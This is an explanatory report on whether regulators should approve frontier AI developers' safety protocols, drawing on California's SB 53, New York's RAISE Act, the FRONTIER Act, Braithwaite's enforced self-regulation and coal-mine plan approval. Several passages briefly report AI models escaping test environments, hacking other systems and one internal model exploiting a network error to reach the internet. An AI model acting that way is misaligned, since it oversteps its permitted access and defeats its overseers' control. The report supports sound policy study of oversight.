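# Regulator approval of safety protocols written by frontier AI developers

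## What a developer's safety protocol is, and what a government can do with one

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These three companies and several others have written safety protocols, which are rules they set for themselves about severe risks. The rules cover how a company will test a new model for dangerous abilities, how it will protect the model from theft and misuse, and when it will hold the model back. Companies and legislatures also call these documents "frontier AI frameworks", "frontier safety policies" or "preparedness frameworks", but the choice of name makes little difference.

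The first protocols were voluntary promises. Since 2025 governments have begun to make them binding, and there are two main approaches. In one, a public body approves the developer's protocol or sends it back, then punishes the developer if it breaks the approved protocol. The criminologist John Braithwaite named this arrangement enforced self-regulation in 1982. In the other, which California and New York have chosen, the developer must publish its protocol and follow it, but no official decides whether the protocol is good enough.

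The laws differ in which companies they cover. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's AI Act puts its most demanding duties on models trained with 10^25 operations or more, a tenth of the Californian figure, and lets EU officials designate smaller models too, as the Washington think tank CSIS explains in *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026). SB 53 concerns the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model might do so by giving expert help with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without human oversight, or by escaping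 its developer's control.

### What a protocol contains

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) divides a protocol into two parts. First, the company specifies in advance the conditions under which continuing without more protection would be too dangerous. Then it commits to adding that protection when the conditions arise, or to stopping if the protection falls short. These conditions are nearly always model capabilities, which companies use as a stand-in for risk because nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe directly.

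A threshold is the level of capability that triggers action. A model crosses OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for instance, if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It crosses the "Critical" threshold if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process itself with the right equipment. The dangers that protocols cover most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

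To find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, the developer runs proxy tests, usually before release and sometimes during training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes running a set of evaluations with score levels fixed beforehand, then adding evidence from expert "red-teamers" (people who probe the model for dangerous behaviour) and outside consultants. The final decision is a "holistic judgment" based on all of this evidence, so a test score alone does not determine it.

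The result determines what the developer must do next. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company cannot release a model at the High level until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and a model at the Critical level needs safeguards even during development. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had become the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The designation required OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards.

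Protocols also cover the security of model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring. Typical defences are encryption, logging and rules requiring several people to approve access.

Finally, someone has to decide whether to release the model. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. Senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Outside experts may advise, but everyone with a vote works for the company or sits on its board.

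Developers' protocols differ in what they cover. Of the twelve that METR compared in December 2025, all described safeguards on release and some form of accountability, but only nine had capability thresholds, eight set conditions for halting development, and seven committed the company to drawing out a model's full abilities when testing it. Cohere's protocol concentrates on harms in particular uses, such as malware and insecure code, more than on catastrophes. xAI's relies heavily on benchmark scores. A law that only requires developers to have a protocol will therefore produce quite different protocols from different companies.

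### From voluntary documents to legal duties

METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first protocol that September. Sixteen companies promised to publish protocols at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more have joined them since. Legal duties followed in 2025. The EU published a code of practice to help developers comply with the AI Act, and California enacted SB 53 in September. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December and its final version in March 2026. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

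As a result, a company may now have two protocols. In May 2026, OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework, which it presented as its response to SB 53 and the EU code and names as its framework under Californian law (OpenAI, 2026). It kept the older Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including practices that go beyond the law. California probably cannot penalise OpenAI for breaking a promise that appears only in the older document.

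### Adequacy and adherence

Suppose a developer commits in its protocol not to release a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon until a filter for blocking dangerous requests has passed a test. In the test, hired specialists spend a week trying to get past the filter.

The developer might release the model even though X failed, or without running Y at all. This is a failure of adherence, because the developer did not do what it had promised. Or it might run Y faithfully, see X pass, and release the model, only for the first determined attacker to get past the filter because a week was too short or the specialists were not very good. In this case the developer kept its promise, but the promise was inadequate, meaning that following it did not keep the risk acceptably low.

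These questions call for different people. An auditor with access to the company's records can usually establish whether X passed Y before the release date. Whether Y was hard enough is a technical judgement about attackers and models, but it also depends on how much risk is acceptable, which is not a technical question. U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July of that year, assigns the two questions to separate reviewers. A yearly audit covers adherence, and a licensed private body assesses adequacy. The bill's standard for adequacy is demanding to certify, because a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both.

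Whether a developer follows its protocol is the easier question only if the protocol is precise. Pistillo reports the complaint that reasonable observers could disagree about what counted as "meaningfully improved assistance" in an early OpenAI threshold. Observers who disagree about that will also disagree about whether the company followed its protocol. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. They also found few outside assessments of whether developers follow their protocols, partly because most protocols are recent and public information is scarce.

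### Approving a protocol and licensing a model

Approving a protocol differs from licensing a model, in which a government gives or refuses permission to train or release one particular model. A regulator that approves protocols decides whether the protocol's test is good enough, and reviews it again only when the developer wants to change it. The developer then applies the approved test to each new model without further permission. A licensing authority checks whether a particular model passed and whether anything else is wrong with it. It has to do this for every model, which matters because the industry releases new ones every few months.

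Much of the public argument has been about licensing. In 2023 OpenAI called for licences for powerful models, as CSIS recounts. The idea came up again in spring 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because of its hacking ability. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, spoke of a process by which models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". He was describing a check on each model, but the order issued in June set up only a voluntary scheme for giving the government access to models before release.

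Approving a protocol can in effect become licensing models if the protocol requires the developer to send the results of Y to the regulator and wait for an answer. Regulators in some industries do something close to this when they judge a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is acceptably safe in a particular use.

### Five roles for government

A government can leave the protocol voluntary. Any reader can then object at any time that Y is too easy, and the developer can ignore them. Officials can still be useful. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's body for evaluating frontier models, has agreements with several developers to test models before release, and it can tell a company that X looks weak. A developer that releases the model without passing Y faces embarrassment and perhaps a claim under general laws against deceiving customers or investors, but it can also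 delete the commitment the day before release.

Alternatively, a government can require the developer to publish its protocol and follow it, as SB 53 and the RAISE Act do. The developer certifies its own adherence, and the state acts if that statement is false or the protocol is broken. Releasing X before it passes Y is then unlawful. In California the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation; in New York, under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the ceiling rises to $3 million for repeat violations. But the state can object only to a breach, and only after it happens, so if Y is a weak test and X passes it, the protocol gives the Attorney General no grounds to sue. The developer may also replace Y with an easier test if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, which could be after X is released. It must summarise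 its risk assessments at release, so an attentive reader might notice the change sooner, but it may redact details to protect trade secrets or security.

A third possibility is to require the developer to file its protocol with a regulator that has power to order changes. The protocol takes effect without prior approval. If the regulator reads it and concludes that a week of testing is too short, it can issue a corrective order requiring a month, before or after the model's release. The developer can then be in breach either by releasing without passing Y or by defying the order. Until the regulator acts, the weak test stands. The drafters of the EU code adopted at least the filing part of this idea. Pistillo quotes a draft in which developers commit to making their protocols available to the EU's AI Office. In New York, a large developer may not develop or deploy a frontier model without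 a current disclosure statement on file, but the items listed in the statute are the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so filing them does not lead to any judgement on Y.

The government may instead license private bodies, usually called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to do the judging. The FRONTIER Act, which was referred to committee on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), would require each of the largest developers to retain an IVO and give it access to unredacted records at any time. The IVO could object that Y is too easy and prescribe a remedy. It would have a reason to object, because it could lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Assessment would be continuous, and the bill's official summary, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section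 Summary* (2026), does not describe an IVO's consent as a condition of release. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. A developer that broke its own commitment on Y could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. A different law could let the IVO veto a release, which would come close to private approval.

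The last option is approval, in which the developer submits its protocol and may not proceed until a public body has decided that it is good enough. UK law on offshore oil and gas calls the equivalent decision on a safety case "acceptance". The regulator can refuse because a week is too short, and it can do so before any model is released under the protocol. If the regulator does nothing, the developer has to wait, whereas under filing it could go ahead. Once approved, the commitment binds the developer much as a regulation would. Releasing the model before X passes Y is an offence or a civil violation, and replacing Y with an easier test needs fresh approval. The regulator may be satisfied that Y is a hard test, but to find out whether the developer ran it, the regulator still needs inspectors, auditors or employees willing to talk.

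## Enforced self-regulation: Braithwaite's proposal and its use in coal mines

The idea of approving a company's own rules comes from the study of corporate crime. *Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite 1982) starts from the observation that governments cannot afford enough inspectors. Braithwaite had interviewed more than 200 senior executives at fifty transnational companies, and found that the companies often inspected themselves better than officials did. At the Australian subsidiary of one American drug company, a single government inspector came for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit. The company's own inspectors came twice a year without warning, usually three at a time, and stayed for more than a week. They could also use methods that officials could not. One quality manager slipped understrength samples into his laboratory's work to see whether the staff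 would report the bad result or write it off as a mistake.

But a company that can police itself may not want to. Braithwaite thought that a company left alone will correct violations that cost it money and some that cost nothing to fix, but will commonly ignore advice that goes further. His proposal keeps the company's own rules and inspectors and backs both with the force of law. Ten years later he revised the article with the legal scholar Ian Ayres. Their book, *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite 1992), presents the model as a middle step between trusting an industry and imposing detailed government rules on it. A firm proposes its own standards because the state will otherwise write harsher ones that are less suited to its business.

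### How the model works

Under Braithwaite's proposal, a company writes rules for its own circumstances and submits them to a regulatory agency. The agency compares them with the legislature's minimum standards and either approves them or returns them as too lax. Citizens' groups can comment before the agency decides. For coal mines, Braithwaite suggested that Congress might tell the agency to reject any rules that would make mines no safer than existing federal law does, or to use its approvals to halve deaths and injuries by a given year.

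Braithwaite considered it an advantage that approved rules can be stricter for some companies than for others. He relied on the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser, who found that as a uniform standard tightens, the cost of complying rises steeply while the expected penalty for ignoring it stays about the same. Eventually, so many firms choose to risk the penalty that overall performance falls. Firms start taking that risk at different levels of strictness, so an agency can get more total protection by demanding more from those that can comply cheaply.

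Once the agency has approved a company's rules, the company must set up an internal compliance group to enforce them. The group's routine reports stay private, because inspectors who expect officials to read their reports will write less frankly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted this argument in 1978, when it required drug-testing laboratories to have quality assurance units and decided not to ask for their findings. Under Braithwaite's proposal, however, the compliance director must tell the agency if the group finds a violation and management lets it continue or refuses to discipline the people responsible, and a director who fails to do so commits a crime.

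Government inspectors then spend most of their time overseeing the company's compliance group. They check that the group is independent of the managers it watches, look at how many violators the company has disciplined, and make occasional spot checks of their own. If they discover a violation that the group reported to managers, who ignored it, they can prosecute the company for the violation and the compliance director for not telling the government. Breaking an approved rule is an offence even though the company wrote the rule.

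### The case for the model

Braithwaite argued that general rules end up either enormous or bland because they have to fit every firm. His example of a bland rule was the requirement in many countries that company accounts be "true and fair". A company charged with breaking such a law can easily find an eminent accountant to call its accounts fair. Rules written for one company can be specific, which makes adherence easier to check and breaches easier to prove.

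He also expected tailored rules to change faster. If researchers discovered that an industrial chemical causes cancer, an agency writing a general rule would have to hear from every industry that uses it, which can take years. Under enforced self-regulation, every company would have to draft stricter rules at once, and the willing ones would be following theirs while the agency argued with the rest. The agency could also let one company replace an outdated test without other companies claiming the same exemption. Later research gives some support to his complaint that general rules change slowly. Coglianese and Kagan (2007), in *Regulation and Regulatory Processes*, describe the "ossification" of American rule-making. Officials who expect courts and the White House budget office to review their work take longer to build a defensible case, and some agencies have reportedly retreated from making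 rules.

Braithwaite also argued from innovation. A regulation tends to preserve the methods in use when it was written, and leading drug companies told him that FDA rules sometimes forced them to use techniques they considered second-best. He accepted that some of the new methods companies invented would be worse than the old ones, and relied on watchful regulators and lawsuits by victims to limit the damage.

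Companies would pay for most of the inspecting, so the price of a product would include the cost of policing its manufacture. Ayres and Braithwaite asked whether this was cheaper for society or only for the government. They concluded that government inspectors are sometimes better value, for example when firms are small or when an inspector's most useful work is spreading good ideas from the best firms to the worst. They also gave a political reason for making firms pay, since they expected regulators in capitalist countries to remain short of money.

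Finally, people are more committed to rules they helped to write. An Australian drug executive told Braithwaite that if his company fudged a research result, it was the Health Department's job to find out. It is harder for a company to take that attitude toward a rule it wrote itself. Braithwaite admitted that the commitment would be weaker if the agency had rejected the company's first draft and the company disliked the final version.

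Nearly all of these arguments compare tailored rules with uniform government rules, and they are much less relevant to whether anybody should approve the tailored ones. A developer covered by California's SB 53 also writes rules for its own circumstances, can change them quickly, pays for its own testing and presumably feels some commitment to them. Approval adds a check on whether the rules are strict enough, so the case for requiring approval rather than just publication must depend mainly on the value of that check.

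Braithwaite described a law that did not require the regulator to approve plans in advance. Under the Clean Water Act, companies that handled oil had to write plans for preventing spills and have a professional engineer certify them. The Environmental Protection Agency reviewed a plan only if oil was spilled, but a company that departed from its plan could still face a penalty of $5,000 a day. This is close to what California now requires of AI developers, except that California does not require an engineer's certification.

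### The weaknesses Braithwaite conceded

Approving a rulebook for every company gives an agency a lot to read, but Braithwaite argued that each rulebook would be simpler to judge than a general regulation, because the agency would not have to imagine how every other industry might exploit the wording. He reported that in coal mining, officials could finish most plan approvals in a couple of person-days, though an innovative plan could take up to thirty. About 90 per cent of dust-control submissions were questionnaires that the agency had supplied and the company had filled in. He conceded that the cost of scrutinising thousands of rulebooks might still exceed the savings from simplicity, but guessed that it would not, and expected cheaper enforcement to make up any difference. To companies worried about delay and paperwork, he answered that a reputable firm already has internal rules and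 would save money by following one rulebook instead of two.

Co-optation, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it regulates, was a harder problem. National campaigners who would fight a lax national standard may not notice a lax permit for one factory. Braithwaite answered that local people sometimes notice more. Mine safety officials told him that miners' protests had sometimes forced the agency to withdraw its approval of a roof plan. But he did not think local vigilance was always enough. Companies could propose how to control coal dust, but he wrote that the limit on dust in the air should be national and non-negotiable, and that a mine that could not meet it should close.

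Braithwaite's weakest reply was to the objection that companies would write rules to suit themselves. Company lawyers would spend longer on the wording than any official, and he expected many companies to slip in provisions whose implications the agency missed. He said there was "no satisfactory answer" except that businesses evade every kind of rule, and that he suspected simple rules would be no easier to evade than complicated ones, though only evidence could settle the question. Ayres and Braithwaite later suggested a partial remedy, a strict set of default rules that would apply to any company without approved rules of its own. A company would have to justify each departure from the defaults. This remedy deals with companies that stall or submit plainly inadequate rules, but it does less about cleverly worded drafts or the incentive to promise little when the law punishes broken promises.

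Lawyers might also object to privately written law. In 1936, in *Carter v. Carter Coal*, the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let coal producers set prices and wages. Braithwaite pointed out that courts had since upheld arrangements in which the government kept the final say, as it would under his proposal. He answered the complaint that different firms would live under different laws by pointing to water-pollution permits, which already varied greatly from plant to plant and could send people to prison if violated. In *The Regulatory State and Beyond*, Scott reports a related worry that enforcement adapted to each firm's behaviour treats similar cases differently and out of public view. He proposes making regulators publish their enforcement policies and what they do under them.

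Readers of Braithwaite's early drafts were most worried about the compliance group, which depends on the company for its salaries. He proposed that its director report to the chief executive or a board committee, and that other compliance staff control promotions and bonuses within the group. In some American drug companies, only the president could overrule the quality director, and only in writing, which few presidents would risk for one batch of a product. Braithwaite had seen such groups win arguments against executives who put profit first. But he accepted that managers could always find ways to make inspectors' lives miserable, even through travel approvals and office assignments, and that no arrangement would make the group fully independent.

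### Approved plans in coal mines

Braithwaite knew of no industry that used the whole model. Coal mining came close to the first half, in which companies write rules, the government approves them and the law punishes violations. It has less of the second half, in which an internal compliance group monitors the company. Specially designated miners check for hazards before each shift and record what they find, but they do not systematically audit the company, and federal inspectors still do much of the monitoring. Coal mines therefore provide better evidence about government approval of company rules than about internal compliance groups.

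Ventilation is one reason a mine might need its own rules. Moving air carries away methane, which can explode, and coal dust, which damages miners' lungs. The airflow a mine needs in each area depends on its layout and the gas in its coal. Since 1969, federal law has therefore required each underground coal mine to have a ventilation plan, in addition to the standards that apply to every mine.

The operator writes the ventilation plan and sends it to a district manager of the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), part of the Department of Labor. *Mine ventilation plan; submission and approval* (2024), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the procedure. At least five days before submitting a plan, the operator must normally notify the miners' representative, who can ask for a copy and send comments to the district manager. The operator also posts the proposal on the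 mine's bulletin board. A manager who refuses approval must list the deficiencies in writing and give the operator a chance to discuss them. The manager must approve the plan before the operator uses it, and must also approve any change to the airflow that could materially affect miners' safety before the operator makes it. MSHA reviews every plan every six months because a mine changes as miners dig.

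A plan specifies details such as the minimum quantity of air for each working section and the number, position, pressure and flow rate of the water sprays that suppress dust. Roof support plans follow a similar procedure. In 1982 the regulations gave criteria for seven methods, and an operator could propose another if it protected miners at least as well.

A court sentenced an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company to sixty days in prison after the company failed to follow its approved roof plan and a roof fall killed one miner and injured another. Braithwaite knew of no other executive who had gone to prison for breaking rules that a company had written and a government had approved.

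A company can be punished for a violation that causes no harm. In a case about car emissions, Chrysler departed from specifications that the government had approved and argued that its cars still met the federal limits, but the court upheld the penalties. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that skipped an approved test could not defend itself by showing that the model turned out to be safe.

American mining law does not require the regulator to approve every mine's ventilation plan. Operators of underground metal and non-metal mines must write one, but according to MSHA's *Mine Ventilation Plan Review Procedures*, they submit it only when the district manager asks in writing. The manager then reviews the plan and comments on it.

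### Why an approved plan is binding

The legal force of coal mine plans was uncertain until a dispute at the Zeigler No. 9 mine in Kentucky. In November 1973 the operator amended the mine's ventilation plan, apparently at the agency's suggestion, to require fire-retardant treatment of wood in doors and other ventilation controls. The following January, an inspector found three untreated doors, each of which would have taken about four hours to paint. The operator missed the deadline and two extensions, so the inspector ordered miners out, and the mine stayed shut for about four hours until the doors were treated.

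The operator had a good argument on the wording of the 1969 Act. Inspectors could issue such an order only for breach of a "mandatory health or safety standard". The Act limited these to standards that Congress had written into the statute and standards that the government later made through an elaborate procedure of consultation with industry, labour and the states. The ventilation plan was neither kind. The operator warned that if plans were enforceable, inspectors could avoid the procedure by insisting that operators put new rules in their plans.

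In *Zeigler Coal Co. v. Kleppe*, Wilkey (1976), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the plan was nonetheless enforceable. A literal reading of the definition would also have made many of the agency's regulations advisory, and Wilkey did not believe Congress had wanted this in a law it passed after the 1968 mine disaster at Farmington, West Virginia. He also gave weight to the Interior Department's own appeals board, which had consistently treated plans as binding.

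Wilkey answered the operator's warning by limiting what a plan may contain. A plan must deal with ventilation and dust, and with the circumstances of the particular mine. If the agency wants a rule suited to nearly all mines, it must use the full procedure. An operator who thinks the agency is demanding too much can refuse to adopt the plan and argue the point at a hearing when the government seeks a penalty. But an operator who has freely adopted a term must keep to it.

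Later decisions favoured different sides. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, or FMSHRC (1985), vacated citations against Carbon County Coal, an operator that had argued that the agency put a general provision in its plan without regard to conditions at the mine, contrary to *Zeigler*. In 2013 another federal appeals court strengthened the agency's position in a case brought by Mach Mining. According to ISHN's *MSHA gets final word on ventilation plans, court rules*, a district manager's refusal to approve a plan stands unless it is arbitrary and capricious, so the operator cannot ask the commission to substitute its own judgement. The right to refuse the agency's terms is less useful to an operator who is likely to lose the dispute and has no approved plan in the meantime.

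MSHA now wants to reduce its district managers' power. Its regulations let a manager require "any additional provisions" in a ventilation plan, beyond the listed contents. In July 2025, MSHA's *Ventilation Plan Approval Criteria* (2025) proposed deleting those words. The agency had tentatively concluded that the power exceeded the statute, was too great for officials not appointed as the Constitution requires, and let them create binding rules without public notice and comment. Managers would still approve plans, but could demand only what the statute and regulations specify. The agency published a similar proposal for roof plans. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Mine Safety Chief Commits to Regulatory Overhaul Plan* (2026) reported that the head of MSHA told a House committee in January 2026 that work on the changes would continue. The agency held hearings on both proposals that September.

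The proposal includes a rare estimate of how much work approval involves. About 215 underground coal mines submit 14 new ventilation plans and 760 revisions a year, and MSHA assumes that half of these have to change because of a manager's discretionary demands. It estimates that ending those demands would save the whole industry only $46,395 a year, mostly from one hour of a supervisor's time per plan. This figure leaves out production lost while a mine waits for an answer. MSHA lists shorter delays among the benefits but does not quantify them. For an AI developer waiting to release a model, delay would probably matter far more than paperwork.

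An AI statute would need to say expressly that breaking an approved protocol is a violation, and what the regulator may demand before approving one. Wilkey upheld the ventilation plans by looking to the Act's purpose and respecting the agency's reading of it, but courts are less likely to do so now. In *Loper Bright* (2024), which MSHA cites against its own rule, the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes.

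### How well frontier AI fits

Braithwaite's model is easier to apply to frontier AI because there are few developers. Even if each review took thirty person-days, a handful of officials could read the dozen protocols that METR compared within a year. But thirty days may be far too low. Coal plans became quick to approve because the agency and the industry had settled on standard ways of controlling dust, whereas almost every AI protocol would count as innovative. Revisions would add to the work, since the average coal mine submits more than three a year. The developers with the main duties under SB 53 can at least afford proper compliance groups.

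Having few firms also makes co-optation more likely. Coglianese and Kagan note that when the costs of regulation fall on a few businesses and the benefits are spread over millions of people, the businesses can organise more easily and tend to have more influence. The miners who got roof plans reversed worked under those roofs and could judge them. Most of the people an AI model might harm have no comparable knowledge of its safeguards, and security restrictions may prevent them from reading the details. A developer's employees are perhaps the nearest equivalent to those miners.

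Insiders' specialised knowledge helps more in checking whether a company follows its protocol than in judging whether the protocol is adequate. Braithwaite tells of a medical director who suspected a scientist of running ten drug trials and inventing the other ninety. As an insider, the director could quietly check how many animals and how much of the drug the scientist had used. Someone inside an AI company could likewise compare a reported test with the computing records. The duty to report overruled findings would also help, because a regulator would hear about it if OpenAI's senior managers overruled a compliance group, as they can now overrule the Safety Advisory Group. But the regulator must first decide whether the protocol is strict enough, and the developer's greater knowledge puts the public at a disadvantage in that decision.

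Fast change is a good reason to let developers write the rules, since a detailed government regulation on testing could be out of date before it took effect. It is a less convincing reason to require a regulator to approve those rules. A coal operator has to wait for the district manager's approval before using a revised plan, and a developer that discovered a better test would have to wait too. The law could let developers adopt stricter rules immediately and require approval only for looser ones. That would keep much of the speed Braithwaite wanted, although it would sometimes be unclear whether a new test is stricter than the one it replaces.

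The strongest case for checking protocols in advance is the severity of the possible harm. It may be tolerable for a regulator to read an oil company's plan only after a spill when spills are fairly common and the damage is limited. Waiting is much less attractive if the first accident could kill thousands of people. Braithwaite's fallback for experiments that go wrong is to compensate the victims, which also fails if the damage is more than the company can pay for.

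Yet Braithwaite was also least willing to let firms negotiate when the potential harm was severe. He wanted the legislature to fix the limit and the company to propose how to meet it, and his replies about co-optation and weak drafting depend heavily on that limit. A legislature would struggle to write an equivalent limit for AI catastrophe, because nobody can measure that risk the way an inspector measures dust in a mine. Unless it finds a workable substitute, the officials who approve protocols will have to decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, which would give them much more discretion than MSHA is now trying to take away from its district managers.

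## The case for regulator approval, and the US bills that would require it

Supporters of regulator approval argue that developers should draft their own safety protocols, because they understand their models better than anyone else, but that a public body should decide whether a draft is good enough before the developer acts on it. They give two reasons for this review. Some of the possible harms are irreversible, so a penalty afterwards would come too late. Developers also have commercial reasons to write lenient rules, and a law that only makes them follow their own rules would not make those rules stricter.

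Few people in the American debate accept every part of this position. Many supporters of strong regulation dislike letting developers draft their own safety protocols, and the main federal bills reflect that by mostly having officials write the standards or judge individual models.

### The argument and its critics

The reason to act early is that nobody knows in advance what a new model will be able to do. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that people often discover a model's capabilities only after training or even releasing it. He considers this untenable when the model could cause serious harm or a thief could steal it. A developer cannot recall stolen or published weights.

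Penalties are a poor substitute for prevention here. SB 53's maximum penalty per violation is a thousandth of the property damage the law treats as catastrophic. Victims could sue for more, and a legislature could raise the maximum, but making a company liable for more than it owns adds no deterrence.

Some critics doubt that the danger is large enough to justify requiring regulator approval. The technology writer Ben Lorica thinks AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe and would normally apply existing laws to particular uses of AI, industry by industry. But Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, also supports security requirements for training and independent access to unreleased models, so even a sceptic may want checks before release. The industry-by-industry approach also leaves it unclear which regulator would deal with a customer who uses a general-purpose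 model to build a weapon.

Another reply is that the government could let developers proceed but keep the power to stop them. The FRONTIER Act, for example, includes emergency orders. Such orders would work fairly well for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can switch it off. They would not retrieve copies of the weights held elsewhere or undo an attack.

The incidents of 2026 also raise a problem for approval that comes only at release. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, complained in November that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". A regulator that examines a model just before release would be too late to prevent an escape during testing. A protocol can also cover training and testing, so approving it could provide protection earlier than licensing the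 release would.

The claim about commercial pressure often rests on what happened with other technologies. Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress failed the public by letting social media companies regulate themselves. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than a dozen other organisations made a similar argument in a September letter to Senate leaders. They wrote that AI companies had released products that endanger users and had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models (ARI, 2026).

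Neither argument shows that developers' thresholds are too lenient. The more relevant problem is that developers control the evidence. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI still depend entirely on evaluations the company produced or outside testers it chose. A company in a hurry could raise a threshold slightly, shorten a test or choose a more lenient tester, and outsiders might have no way to tell.

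However, developers also lose money and trust when something goes wrong, and they sometimes hold back without a regulator telling them to. Lorica writes that OpenAI paused some training after an internal model exploited a network error in September 2026 and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI also classified Astra as Critical under its own protocol, which required it to do more work on safeguards. These cases show that one heavily scrutinised company can act against its short-term interest, but they are weak evidence of how a company would behave if it were falling behind and desperate to release. Schiff observes that the largest AI companies are themselves asking for regulation, possibly because it is easier for a company to run a slow, careful test if its rivals have to run one too.

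Requiring developers to follow their own rules does not by itself make the rules good. The dispute is over whether a regulator could do better. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines OpenAI's published blueprint for federal regulation. The blueprint's most important requirements, including evaluations for severe risks and third-party audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist. The institute objects that the blueprint presents its requirements as a list of duties, even though some cannot start until others are finished.

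The institute's objection applies to every scheme that tries to assess adequacy, but it is especially awkward for approval.

 

If an official approves a week-long filter test without good evidence about how attackers behave, the test still rests on the developer's guess, but the public may trust that guess more because of the approval. However, a regulator can reject a plainly weak protocol even if it can't certify a good one. Three of the twelve protocols that METR compared had no capability thresholds, and an official could reject those without new scientific research.

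People who otherwise agree are divided on the next step, that developers should write the draft. Belfield would have developers submit their own risk assessments, partly because they already assess risk when they plan a large training run. Lorica accepts that regulators will need technical input from developers but does not think developers should write the rules. ARI's coalition asked the Senate for standards set by "the government, not AI companies".

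Braithwaite's division of labour, in which the government sets the limit and the company proposes how to meet it, would satisfy much of that demand. For AI, though, the limit would probably be a phrase such as "acceptably low risk", and whoever drafts the protocol would strongly influence what the phrase means in practice.

These arguments, if right, show only that someone independent should judge the protocol in advance, not that the judge should be a public body. In its recommendations for a federal framework, ARI argues that the government has to do the job at first because no independent private market for checking AI developers exists yet, and that it must keep the power to act if private checkers later fail. Whoever judges the protocol also has to decide how much risk the public should bear, and voters can hold a government responsible for that decision more easily than they can a private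 firm.

Critics answer that the government may not be able to do this well. Lorica expects agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand the technology. He would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products against independent standards. But he warns that before the financial crisis, banks paid the credit rating agencies that gave top grades to bad mortgage securities. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends licensed private verifiers by arguing that the necessary tests have not been invented. The lack of tests is a reason to involve more people in inventing them, but it does not settle who should make the final decision.

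### Belfield's staged path

Belfield's proposal could start without the missing methods, because it begins with duties that developers can already meet and tightens them as models become more dangerous. At first, developers would have to notify the government before a very large training run. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a safety case, with evidence about the model's expected capabilities, its security and the plans for testing it. Eventually a regulator might have to approve the run before it began, as regulators already do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments.

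Release would work in a similar way. Developers would share their test results, then independent bodies such as government AI safety institutes would run their own tests. Finally, a regulator could decide whether to authorise the release of a high-risk model, and could first ask for more tests or stronger safeguards.

Two other sets of duties would support these. Security requirements would become stricter over time, and auditors would look for secret training runs by checking how companies use large data centres. They could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an unreported run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was computing. To make developers take part, governments could let only those that complied accumulate large numbers of advanced chips.

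In its final stage, the plan would license training runs and models rather than approve protocols. It also uses computing power as a proxy for danger. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, let developers build powerful models without huge concentrations of chips.

### S. 5616: a government test and a veto

Mitt Romney and four other senators, from both parties, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) in December 2024, less than three months after California's governor vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department and would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that SB 53 later used. It lapsed within weeks, when that Congress ended, but it shows in detail how a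 federal veto over releases might work.

The office's head, an Under Secretary of Commerce, would have had a year to design a test of whether a model increased chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks above a baseline. The baseline was a person's ability to create such a threat without access to any model the bill covered. A developer therefore could not have excused a dangerous model by pointing out that a competitor had already released one just as dangerous.

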